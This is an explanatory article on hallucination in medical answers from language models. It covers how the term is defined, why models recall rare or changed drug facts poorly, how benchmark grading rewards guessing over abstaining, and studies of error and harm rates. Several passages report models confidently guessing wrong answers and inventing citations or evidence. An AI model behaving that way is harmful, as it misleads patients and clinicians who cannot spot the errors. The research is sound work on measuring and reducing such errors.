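# Hallucination in medical answers from language models, and the case for using models as reasoning engines instead of knowledge stores

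## What counts as a hallucination in a medical answer?

A statement in a language model's answer that is false or that nothing supports is usually called a hallucination. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing, such as web pages, books and journal articles, and then train it further to answer questions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People ask them medical questions, such as what a symptom might mean, whether two drugs are safe to take together, or how much of a medicine to take, and some of the answers contain hallucinations.

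In one proposed remedy, a search system fetches passages from trusted medical sources, and the model draws its conclusions from them instead of from what it learned in training. Proponents call the model a "reasoning engine", as opposed to a store of knowledge. Whether the approach works depends on which faults it is meant to fix, and researchers disagree about which faults count as hallucinations. Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, reviewed the medical literature up to July 2026 and report no consensus on the term or its definition. Only 21 of the 2,051 records they found met their criteria, and only five of those 21 contained empirical tests.

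### Answering from memory and answering with a text in view

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. A trained model can state many facts that nobody entered individually. Those it can state from its parameters alone make up its parametric knowledge. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) measured this knowledge in models of up to about 11 billion parameters by training them to answer questions with no outside text to consult, a task it named "closed-book question answering". A chatbot gives a closed-book answer when it states the maximum daily dose of a drug without access to search.

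The alternative is retrieval, in which a program searches a document collection or the web for passages relevant to the question. It adds them to the model's input so the model can use them when it writes its answer.

*NanoKnow* (2026) tested nanochat, a family of small models, with and without a passage that contained the answer. Without the passage, larger models were more accurate because they memorise more of their training text. Every model did much better with the passage, though the relative gain shrank as the models grew. The researchers took the passages from the models' own training text, so exposure to a fact in training does not guarantee that a model can produce it later.

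### Competing definitions

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term in language research back to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then used it for any statement that the source document did not support, even a true one. They called a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicted the source and extrinsic if it went beyond what the source could confirm. Once people began asking chatbots questions without a source document, the term came to mean a fluent statement that is factually wrong.

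An answer can be a hallucination in one of these two senses, unfaithful to a source or false about the world, but not in the other. Liu and colleagues imagine a model whose input states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call that a hallucination, while one who studies general question answering might not. The same problem could arise in medicine if a clinic letter recorded a patient's dose as ten times the usual one and a model summarising the letter wrote down the usual dose instead. The summary would give a correct dose for the drug but misreport the letter, and a doctor who relied on it would not learn that the patient may be taking an overdose.

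Some clinical graders apply both tests. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025), a response fails if any claim lacks support in the supplied input or is medically false. Invented lab values and doses fail, as do references to guidelines that the input does not mention.

One of the five empirical studies in Heydari and Alavi's review is Kim and colleagues' 2025 evaluation of eleven models. It defines a medical hallucination as any output that is factually incorrect, logically inconsistent or unsupported by authoritative clinical evidence, in a way that could alter a clinical decision. This definition covers bad reasoning as well as factual errors. It excludes errors that could not affect a clinical decision, so a wrong date for a drug's discovery would rarely count. *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* similarly observes that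 the medical field looks at hallucinations mainly in terms of the harm they might do.

Liu and colleagues think that all such definitions share one structure and differ only in their settings. Anyone who labels an output a hallucination has to fix three things:

- W, a reference for what is true (a source document, a database, a set of clinical guidelines);
- V, the part of W that the model can see when it answers;
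- P, a policy for which source wins when two of them conflict.

An output y, written in response to an input x, consists of separate claims. A function T(x, c), which depends on W and P, labels each claim c as true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination if and only if T labels at least one of its claims false. For a dose question, W could be the current drug label. V is then empty for a closed-book answer, and retrieval fills it.

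The formula is useful mainly because it exposes choices that people otherwise leave unstated. One that matters a good deal in medicine is whether to count a claim that comes out as "unknown" as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues don't, whereas Kim and colleagues count claims that lack authoritative support. Suppose a model recommends a dose for a rare disease in which nobody has run a trial. Nobody could prove the recommendation false, but most doctors would want a warning about it, so Kim and colleagues' medical definition seems better here.

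*HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), defines hallucination more narrowly, as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input. It treats correctness about the world separately, as factuality. In its example, a user asks in December 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, and a model whose training text ends in September 2023 names Tokyo. The answer is wrong because Paris had hosted the Games by then, but it doesn't count as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. Bang and colleagues argue that the two problems need separate measurements because teaching a model to decline when it is unsure reduces invention but adds no new facts, while supplying fresh documents does add them.

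That is a sensible way to sort causes, but Bang and colleagues also exempt any statement that some part of the training data supports. The web holds plenty of bad medical advice, so a model could repeat a dangerous dose from a forum post without hallucinating by their definition. *Do No Harm?* (2026), a study of medical chatbots on the web, takes nearly the opposite position by counting outdated and incomplete content as clinical hallucination.

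### The dispute over the word

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception of something that is not there, but a language model answering a typed question perceives nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) still use the word for overconfident, "plausible falsehoods" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, though they note that the human experience is fundamentally different. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) call for a more exact metaphor in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*. Confabulation, the alternative in their title, is the clinical term for filling gaps in memory with invented material without intending to deceive.

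*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a "confabulation" as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, in that it varies with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the molecular target of the cancer drug sotorasib under identical instructions, a model sometimes gave KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not. The paper distinguishes confabulations from errors that a model repeats every time because it learned them from bad data. Asking the same question several times tends to expose a confabulation but will not expose a consistent error.

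The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater prefer "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to the truth. They argue that even a chatbot's true statements are true only by accident, and that "hallucination" wrongly suggests a mind that normally sees the world as it is. Their term does not help to tell one wrong answer from another. Hatem and colleagues suggest the blander "AI misinformation". Neither alternative has replaced "hallucination" in medical papers.

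### One dose question, five faults

In medical answers, a hallucination can be defined as a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the evidence. Four other faults are similar, and a loose reading of this definition would include most of them. They are worth distinguishing because they have different causes.

Imagine a made-up drug called belotrine. Its current label gives a standard dose of 10 mg twice a day. The dose must be halved if the patient's eGFR, a blood-test estimate of how well the kidneys filter, is below 30, and the patient needs a potassium test after one week. Until last year the label gave 20 mg twice a day, with the same rule about kidneys. A woman with an eGFR of 25 asks a chatbot how much belotrine she should take. The right answer is 5 mg twice a day, with a potassium test after a week.

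| Fault | The chatbot's answer | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 40 mg once a day. | No label, old or new, ever gave this dose. |
| Outdated answer | The standard dose is 20 mg twice a day. With your kidneys, take half: 10 mg twice a day. | This was correct until last year. |
| Omission | 5 mg twice a day. | The dose is right, but the potassium test is missing. |
| Faulty inference | The standard dose is 10 mg twice a day, and patients with an eGFR below 30 take half. Yours is 25, so take 10 mg twice a day. | Both facts about the drug are right, and the conclusion does not follow from them. |
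| False citation | 5 mg twice a day, with a potassium test after a week, according to a trial in a kidney journal. | The advice is right, but the trial does not exist. |

The outdated answer and the faulty inference both lead to a recommendation of 10 mg twice a day, double what the woman should take, so a grader who looks only at the final dose cannot tell them apart. Giving the model the current label could correct the outdated answer, but it would do little for the faulty inference, because there the model had already stated the current facts correctly.

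Omissions are easy to overlook because every sentence in the answer may be true. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) counted omissions separately from hallucinations. Doctors checked 450 clinical notes that a model had written from consultation transcripts. A sentence in a note counted as a hallucination if the transcript held no evidence for it, and a sentence in the transcript counted as an omission if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. The doctors found 191 hallucinations among 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and 1,712 omissions among 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). They judged 84 of the hallucinations and 286 of the omissions to be major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or management if nobody corrected them. A count of hallucinations alone would have missed about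 three quarters of the major errors. The percentages do not carry over to answering patients' questions, which is a different task, but both kinds of error need to be counted there too.

The false citation is a borderline case because the trial is invented but the medical advice in the last row is correct. Heydari and Alavi list "citation hallucinations" as a separate type, which covers fabricated references and real ones that are inaccurate or irrelevant. The woman cannot use the false citation to check the advice, and if she does not try to, it may make her more confident in the answer than she should be.

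Which rows count as hallucinations depends on the definition. The rule in *Do No Harm?* counts both the outdated answer and the omission, while the rule in *HalluLens* excludes the outdated answer. The faulty inference counts under Kim and colleagues' requirement of logical consistency. Two studies could therefore grade the same five answers correctly by their own definitions and publish different hallucination rates. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes more generally that the choice of definition directly shapes what a benchmark measures.

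### Why medicine is a hard case

Many medical questions are knowledge-intensive, meaning the answer depends on a specific fact that nobody can work out from general principles. A doctor with a good grasp of physiology might suspect that belotrine needs a lower dose in kidney disease, but could not derive the number 30, which somebody chose and wrote down. Small errors also matter more than they do in ordinary prose. The right and wrong answers about sotorasib differ by only one letter, but they name different mutations.

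Medical facts also change as regulators revise labels and professional bodies revise guidelines, while a model's parametric knowledge stays fixed after training. Afroogh argues in *Beyond the Factual vs. Hallucinatory Dichotomy* that dividing answers into factual and hallucinatory cannot fit a field whose knowledge keeps changing. The paper proposes three classes instead: responses that people can verify now, responses that they can examine only tentatively, and predictions. This scheme usefully makes the date of an answer part of its assessment, but a patient who needs a dose tonight still needs to know whether the answer is right.

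People mostly ask chatbots medical questions because they don't know the answer, and a wrong reply uses the same clinical vocabulary and even tone as a right one. To the woman with poor kidneys, "40 mg once a day" looks as medical as "5 mg twice a day". *Do No Harm?* describes detection as especially difficult for non-experts, since subtle flaws often go unnoticed. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (2026), a survey of medical reasoning models, adds that the models can be overconfident when they are wrong and often give no authoritative source that a clinician could check. Experts do better, but detection still takes them effort. Asgari and colleagues assigned two clinicians to every sentence of every note, with the transcript at hand, and still needed a senior colleague to settle the disagreements.

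## Why do language models get medical facts wrong from memory?

A language model learns facts about drugs as a by-product of being trained to predict text, and it has no internal list of facts to look up. It learns facts that many documents repeat far better than facts that few mention.

### How predicting text stores a fact

The first stage of training, pretraining, uses a huge collection of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives the start of a passage and computes a probability for every token that could come next. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the penalty is −log p, which is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters very slightly, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this with more text.

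Suppose the training text includes the sentence "The standard dose of belotrine is 10 mg twice a day", about the made-up drug from the dose example above. One adjustment to the model's parameters makes "10" a little more probable after "The standard dose of belotrine is". The dose is spread across many parameters, which also help to predict the doses of other drugs, and millions of later sentences adjust them in other directions. If hundreds of documents give the dose in different wordings, the small adjustments add up and the model will produce it reliably. If only one document gives it, little of that adjustment's effect may remain by the end of training.

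The general form of a dose sentence, however, appears in many thousands of documents. The model will therefore continue "The standard dose of belotrine is" with a number, a unit and a frequency, whether or not the number is right. If 5, 10 and 20 mg all have similar probabilities, the model may pick any of them, and it will state the dose as fluently as it would for aspirin.

### Early experiments on rare facts

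Early results encouraged researchers to think of models as stores of facts. According to the 2025 survey *Memory in Large Language Models*, *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* was the first systematic study of the facts in pretrained models, and it suggested that the models' memory might supplement or even replace traditional databases.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how this memory depends on the training text. For each quiz question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The counts are rough, because only a third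 of the 300 matched documents that the team checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

Questions about rare facts might simply be harder, so the team ran two checks. In the first, people who could read a relevant article did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. This shows that the questions are easy with the text in view, but it doesn't show much about how hard they are to answer from memory. For the second check, which is better evidence, the team trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions (about 30% of the training text), and retrained it. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It barely changed on questions that had few, because the original model had already done badly on those.

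*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2022) tested ten models on 14,000 questions, using Wikipedia page views as a proxy for how often people write about a subject. On the 4,000 questions about the least-viewed subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters got 15% right, and the far larger GPT-3 got only 19%. Size helped mainly with popular subjects. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky, since models often gave the most common answer of the right type, such as "red" for a question about a colour. A model could likewise get the dose of an unfamiliar drug right by giving the most common dose.

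Kandpal and colleagues also found that accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Extending that trend, they estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on these facts, more than 5,000 times as many as BLOOM. They expected little help from collecting more web text, because the collections they compared were mostly alike in which facts they covered heavily and which they neglected.

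### The drug facts that text leaves out

A drug's popularity alone cannot explain which facts a model recalls about it, because a well-known drug can have little-known dangers. In *LABEL*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) compared indications (the conditions a drug treats) with contraindications (conditions that make it dangerous to take) for the same drugs. For example, myasthenia gravis is a contraindication for ciprofloxacin, a common antibiotic, because the drug can worsen the muscle weakness that the disease causes.

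The team took three indications and three contraindications for each of 574 drugs from a medical database and searched for them in ordinary reference text. Wikipedia articles included 20% of the indications and 10% of the contraindications. Abstracts of medical research papers included 26% and 11%, even though half of the searches were specifically for harms. Labels approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covered indications and contraindications about equally. The matching was strict for both kinds of fact, so an article warning about "liver disease" did not count as including a contraindication of cirrhosis.

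Rayeed and colleagues then tested five versions of Qwen2.5, an open model, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on closed-book questions with five options. Accuracy rose by 18.3 percentage points from the smallest to the largest version on indications, but by only 5.0 on contraindications, where it stayed close to the 20% expected from random guessing. Commercial chatbots run on much larger models, so they probably do better. The uneven improvement is still worrying, because someone who tested a larger model by asking what drugs are for would overestimate the quality of its advice about who should avoid them.

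### Recall in the newest models

Models have improved a great deal since 2022. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests them on 6,000 closed-book questions in six domains, including health. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources and kept those that only an expert would be likely to answer. Models are told to answer only if they are confident. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and a partly correct answer or an abstention (declining to answer or admitting to not knowing) earns nothing. The net score is the average multiplied by 100, so it runs from −100 to 100.

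When Artificial Analysis launched its AA-Omniscience test in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. Only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero. The company reported that the best accuracy had reached 56% by March 2026. In autumn 2026, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* dropped questions that had become too easy, and Claude Fable 5.1 still answered 68% of the remaining questions correctly. This rise in one year suggests that the quadrillion-parameter estimate was too pessimistic, although the questions differ from those of 2022 and the leading developers don't publish the sizes of their models.

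A model can have high accuracy without being careful. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, but its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% wrongly. That means it gave wrong answers to roughly two thirds of the questions it failed to get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and gave wrong answers to only 11% of the questions it failed to get right, which implies that it answered about 59% of all the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly. It recalled fewer facts than Claude Fable 5.1 but made less than a quarter as many errors. Gemini 4 Carbon's pattern is probably safer for someone asking about a dose.

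These totals combine health with law, software and other subjects, so they are only a rough measure of how well a model recalls medical facts. The ranking can change by domain. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found Grok 4 the strongest model on health questions, while Claude 4.1 Opus led overall.

### A lower bound on errors

Kalai and colleagues proved in 2025 that pretraining produces some false statements even when the training text contains none. They restated the proof and added experiments in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

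The proof connects writing a statement with judging one. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones, drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random. The task is to label each statement as valid or not. Any language model can serve as the judge if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues show that

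error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the share of real text that those statements make up.

The factor of two comes from the two ways the judge can fail. It can accept a false statement, which the model produces with probability above 1/|E| but the test contains with probability only 1/(2|E|). It can also reject a valid statement because the model gave it too little probability. If the model is well calibrated, the missing probability has to go to other low-probability statements, and when errors greatly outnumber valid statements, most of it goes to errors. Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could reduce its penalty just by rescaling its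 probabilities.

Judging whether a statement is correct is easy where there is a pattern to learn, as with spelling, and impossible where there is none. Kalai and colleagues compare this to sorting photographs of pets. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no program could learn to determine each animal's birthday from its photograph.

For arbitrary facts like these, the bound is simpler. The error rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should give a wrong date for at least about 20% of birthdays. The bound holds even for a program with a perfect memory, because the share of facts seen once indicates how many facts the text left out. Alan Turing devised this estimate. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, there is roughly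 a 20% chance that the next bird will belong to a species the birdwatcher hasn't seen before.

The full statement subtracts several corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays m is 364. With 100 million examples and s at 20%, the bound comes to about 18%, less δ.

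The corrections matter more in medicine, where many questions have few plausible answers. If a dose question has 20 plausible answers, the same calculation gives only about 8%. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether two drugs interact, 2/m equals 2 and the bound falls below zero. A model might still answer such questions badly, but this formula is no reason to expect it.

The result also depends on several assumptions:

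- Each correct answer is random and unrelated to the others. Medical facts are only partly like this, since drugs of the same class often share side effects and interactions.
- The training text contains no errors. Real text does, and Kalai and colleagues expect that to raise the error rate.
- The questions that people ask follow the same distribution as those in the training text.
- The model stays calibrated, so that δ is small.

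The last assumption explains why the bound need not apply to a finished chatbot. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood, nor would one that answered a fixed set of questions from a correct database and declined the rest. Both would be badly calibrated as imitations of the training text, so δ would be too large for the bound to imply any minimum rate of false statements. Developers can move a model in this direction after pretraining by teaching it to abstain. Looking things up also avoids the bound, because the formula for arbitrary facts covers only what a program can learn from its training examples, and a drug label placed in the model's input supplies a fact that those examples may have lacked.

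An earlier version of the theorem, by Kalai and Vempala in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not cover questions or abstentions. It also had no notion of truth apart from the training source, as *Innovation* (2026) points out. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it could produce any statement absent from Wikipedia, even a correct one. The 2025 version is more relevant to medicine because it separates valid statements from errors.

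The share of facts that appear only once in the training data does not predict every kind of hallucination. Authors and journals tend to mention a publication many times, so few references should appear only once. Yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may be a poor way to store them.

### Why grading rewards guessing

Models can learn to abstain, but they often guess instead, which Kalai and colleagues blame on the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with any chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing. With a 10% chance, for example, it gains an average of 0.1 points by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Of ten influential tests they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and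 the tenth gave only partial credit.

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and grade accordingly. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, then

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. Take a threshold of 0.75 and a model whose answer has a 0.6 chance of being right. The penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points, so the expected score for answering is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. The model should abstain and take the zero. Under ordinary right-or-wrong grading the same guess has an expected score of +0.6, so the model should answer.

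A threshold of 0.9 makes the penalty 9 points, and 0.99 makes it 99. A question about the maximum dose of an opioid should have a much higher threshold than one about the year the drug was discovered. Kalai and colleagues agree that penalties would ideally reflect real harm, but they think harm varies too much between situations for everyone to accept one figure. Stating the threshold in each question avoids the need to agree on one figure.

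Ordinary grading counts only correct answers, so it can hide large differences in how often models are wrong. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. O4-mini ranks slightly higher on accuracy, although it made nearly three times as many errors. If a correct answer earns one point, an error loses one, and an abstention scores zero, o4-mini averages −0.51 and GPT-5-thinking-mini −0.04.

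Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce errors. A model answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but it also cut correct ones from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. The team then told four leading models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four would still have scored higher by never answering.

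This is good evidence that the models were overconfident and that common tests don't penalize overconfidence, but weaker evidence that the tests caused it. To show that, someone would have to train two otherwise identical models under different grading rules. Still, developers choose between models partly by their test scores, so the explanation is plausible, and changing the scoring would take little effort.

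Abstaining also has a downside in medicine, because a model that always declines doesn't help someone who needs an answer tonight. Often the best reply is a request for more information. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (2026) studied models that commit to a medical answer too early. Of its 861 sampled questions, 361 lacked details needed for a proper answer, and 180 of those described a potentially urgent problem. Smaller models can also be poor at judging when to decline. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters abstained on 17% to 40% of medical exam questions, depending on the set-up, although its accuracy never rose above 21% when it could abstain.

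### Facts that change after training

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date of the newest text in its training data. A drug approved after that date is missing from the model's memory. A guideline revised after that date causes a different problem, because the model may have learned the old version well.

If a model's training ended before belotrine's label changed, its training data would contain only the old dose, perhaps in hundreds of documents, and the model would give that dose with high confidence every time. The scoring rule above would not prevent this mistake, because it discourages only low-confidence answers.

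Retraining the model after the change may not fully solve the problem, because the web would still hold years of pages with the old dose and only a few with the new one. Reference works can also be slow to catch up. Rayeed and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Hwang, Bourgeois and Seeger, which found that more than a third of Wikipedia's drug articles had not been updated within a year of an FDA safety warning. A model can therefore give outdated advice even when the change happened well before its official cutoff.

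In principle, a model may handle an entirely new drug more easily than a revised guideline. Kalai and colleagues observe that a small model that has learned no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned some must estimate how reliable its knowledge is. Similarly, an unfamiliar drug name could prompt a model to abstain, but a familiar question about a revised guideline contains no sign that the answer has changed. However, a new drug's name may resemble those of older drugs in its class, and the model may give their doses instead.

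There is little direct evidence on newly approved drugs. *A collaborative large language model for drug analysis*, which describes a system called DrugGPT, introduced two question sets, DrugBank-QA and COVID-Moderna, that can test models on drugs missing from their training data. Such tests are difficult to build for commercial models such as GPT-4 because their developers do not disclose the training text. The tests also go out of date, since a drug that is new to one model may be in the training text of the next. General recall tests do not provide this evidence either. In the original AA-Omniscience test, published in November 2025, fewer than 2% of the questions were about facts that first became available that year. A study called ChronoEvo provides a more direct test for revised guidelines.

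### The most and least exposed questions

A model answering from memory should be most likely to get a fact wrong when few documents state it, when it can't be inferred from other facts, and when it has changed recently. Facts about rare diseases appear in few documents almost by definition. Facts about newly approved drugs also appear in few documents, and they have changed recently.

Models are prone to errors about drug interactions because there are so many combinations of drugs. The 574 drugs in Rayeed and colleagues' sample form 164,451 possible pairs. Most of those pairs are probably harmless, but a model must have learned which ones are not, and there may be little text about any one pair even if both drugs are well known. Knowing how the body breaks down each drug can help a model predict some interactions, so it does not have to memorise them all.

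The usual adult dose of a common painkiller appears in many documents, so a model will probably get it right. The dose for a small child, or for someone with an eGFR below 30, appears in far fewer, and it may depend on an arbitrary cut-off like belotrine's. The patients who need an adjusted dose are often the ones a mistake would harm most.

A drug's familiarity is a reasonable first guess at the risk that a model will get facts about it wrong, but it can mislead. *When helpfulness backfires* ranked drugs by how often their generic names occur in large training collections, as a rough measure of how familiar they are to a model. Kandpal and colleagues found that counting mentions of the subject alone stopped predicting accuracy when few documents mentioned the subject and the answer together. A model may therefore be unfamiliar with ciprofloxacin's danger to people with myasthenia gravis,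 even though the drug's name is familiar.

Models are least likely to make mistakes about stable facts that textbooks, websites and research papers all repeat. Examples include what metformin treats, which organ makes insulin and the common symptoms of a heart attack. Kalai and colleagues give country capitals as a non-medical example of facts that models rarely get wrong, for the same reason. Models can still get a common fact wrong if a popular myth contradicts it or if the official advice has recently changed.

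## How often are medical answers wrong, and what harm has followed?

Only the companies that run chatbots have the conversations, so nobody else can say what share of the chatbots' medical answers are wrong. Outside researchers test models on questions they choose themselves. Some count measured errors, which are faults a grader finds in an answer. Others estimate potential harm, which is how often an answer could injure a patient who followed it. Evidence of observed harm, which is injury to a real person who acted on an answer, comes mostly from individual cases.

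### How researchers count errors

The most trusted way to check medical answers is to have clinicians read them, but this is slow, and clinicians often disagree. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, asked 12 reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, whether errors planted in chatbot answers could change a patient's diagnosis or management. Two reviewers judged each of 117 answers and agreed on 81 (69%). Much of the disagreement was about faults such as overconfidence and invented evidence, which affect a reader's trust in the advice more than the advice itself.

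Reviewers can agree more closely when they have precise criteria. In *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, five reviewers rated the safety of 300 answers about diabetic nerve pain. Their agreement was 0.87 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the team asked each chatbot each question only once. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, recommend repeated runs because answers vary.

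A rubric, or written list of criteria, makes grading faster. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI built with 262 doctors from 60 countries. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, it contains 5,000 realistic scenarios and 48,000 criteria, and the language model GPT-4.1 scores the answers. The criteria cover communication, completeness, context and instruction-following as well as accuracy.

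A rubric can penalise only the mistakes its writers anticipated. For the belotrine question, a rubric might award points for halving the dose and for mentioning the potassium test. An answer could do both, add that belotrine is safe with every other medicine, and still get full marks.

Farrow and colleagues measured how often this happens. They had OpenAI's o3 model answer 500 HealthBench questions, and a second model then inserted a single error into copies of the answers, such as a wrong dose or a missed contraindication. They did the same with two other benchmarks, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench. On all three, the most common result was a tie, in which the damaged answer scored exactly the same as the original. They summarised the results as

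A = (wins + ½ × ties) / pairs

where a win is a pair in which the original scored higher. A rubric that always preferred the original would have an A of 1, and one that could not tell the answers apart would have an A of 0.5. HealthBench did best of the three, with 0.599. That means the original beat the damaged copy in only about 20 percentage points more of the pairs than it lost. Clinicians agreed strongly that wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds could change a patient's care, yet the rubrics were especially poor at detecting them.

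Planted errors may differ from those that models make naturally, so the experiment does not measure how many natural errors HealthBench misses. It is still strong evidence that a good rubric score does not guarantee an answer free of hallucinations. Farrow and colleagues also tried checking each claim against search results. In 380 pairs that the rubric had scored as ties, this method found and rejected the planted error about 78% of the time, but it also rejected claims in 55% of the original answers, and nobody checked whether those claims were wrong.

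Using a model as the judge causes further problems because the judge's own knowledge has gaps. When Farrow and colleagues told a judge model to look for fabricated evidence, it often flagged real studies, especially ones published after its knowledge cutoff. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) used two judge models for most of the open-ended tests in *Medmarks* to reduce the bias of any one judge. They noticed that some newer judges have enough knowledge to correct a poor reference answer. That can make a grade more accurate, but it also makes the grade depend on which judge gave it.

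Automated scores are also easy to misread. *Do No Harm?* sampled 1,500 custom medical chatbots from OpenAI's store, and 25–30% of them fell below the researchers' cut-off for factual accuracy. This is a share of chatbots, so it does not measure how often answers were wrong. Each chatbot received one medical exam scenario five times, and a model graded the replies. A chatbot's popularity had almost no correlation with its accuracy, so a patient cannot use popularity to choose a safe one.

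*MedHallu* (2025) tests whether a model can recognise a false answer. It contains 10,000 medical questions with model-generated hallucinated answers. Models had the most trouble with false answers that were close in meaning to the true ones, and they were more precise when they could reply "not sure". The test does not measure how often a model hallucinates, and a model that recognises a false dose may still produce one when a patient asks.

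Detecting these subtle errors depends heavily on having specific facts to check. Farrow and colleagues graded 490 pairs from MedHallu with detailed rubrics, some of which drew on the reference information behind the correct answers. On the hardest pairs, A was 0.79. Removing the criteria that checked specific facts lowered A to 0.66 and raised the share of ties from under 4% to 39%.

### Potential harm in specialist consultations

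The most careful study of potential harm is NOHARM, a benchmark built from questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists about their patients. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) selected 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, from 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford in 2023 and 2024. They altered the details to protect patients' privacy. They also wrote ten variants of each case that changed the description but not the correct advice, for 1,100 tasks in all.

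For each case, the team listed actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or arranging follow-up. The lists totaled 4,249 actions. A panel of 29 board-certified physicians, 23 of them specialists or subspecialists, rated the actions from 1 to 9, with three physicians independently rating each one. Actions scoring 7 or more belonged in a good answer, and those scoring 3 or less did not. Leaving out an action rated 9 or recommending one rated 1 was a potentially severe error, but it counted as "moderate" unless all three raters agreed that the harm would be severe.

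In the mid-2026 revision of their study, Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources. The systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, with the four clinical tools having the lowest rates. The models included earlier generations, so the upper figure may not apply to the best models of 2026. Every model did worse on reworded cases, although the right advice had not changed.

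More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, and the rest were harmful recommendations. For comparison, the team also scored a hypothetical doctor who did nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Doing nothing involves no bad recommendations, so these must be the cases with at least one action that all three raters thought would be severely harmful to omit. In the other 63%, a model could make a severe error only by recommending something dangerous. The overall rates therefore understate how often the weaker models failed when an omission could do severe harm.

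A severe-harm rate differs from a hallucination rate because it can include harm from omissions, which put no false statement in the answer. NOHARM also doesn't count a hallucination as an error unless it affects a listed action, so a model could invent a statistic about a disease, recommend all the right tests, and get a perfect score.

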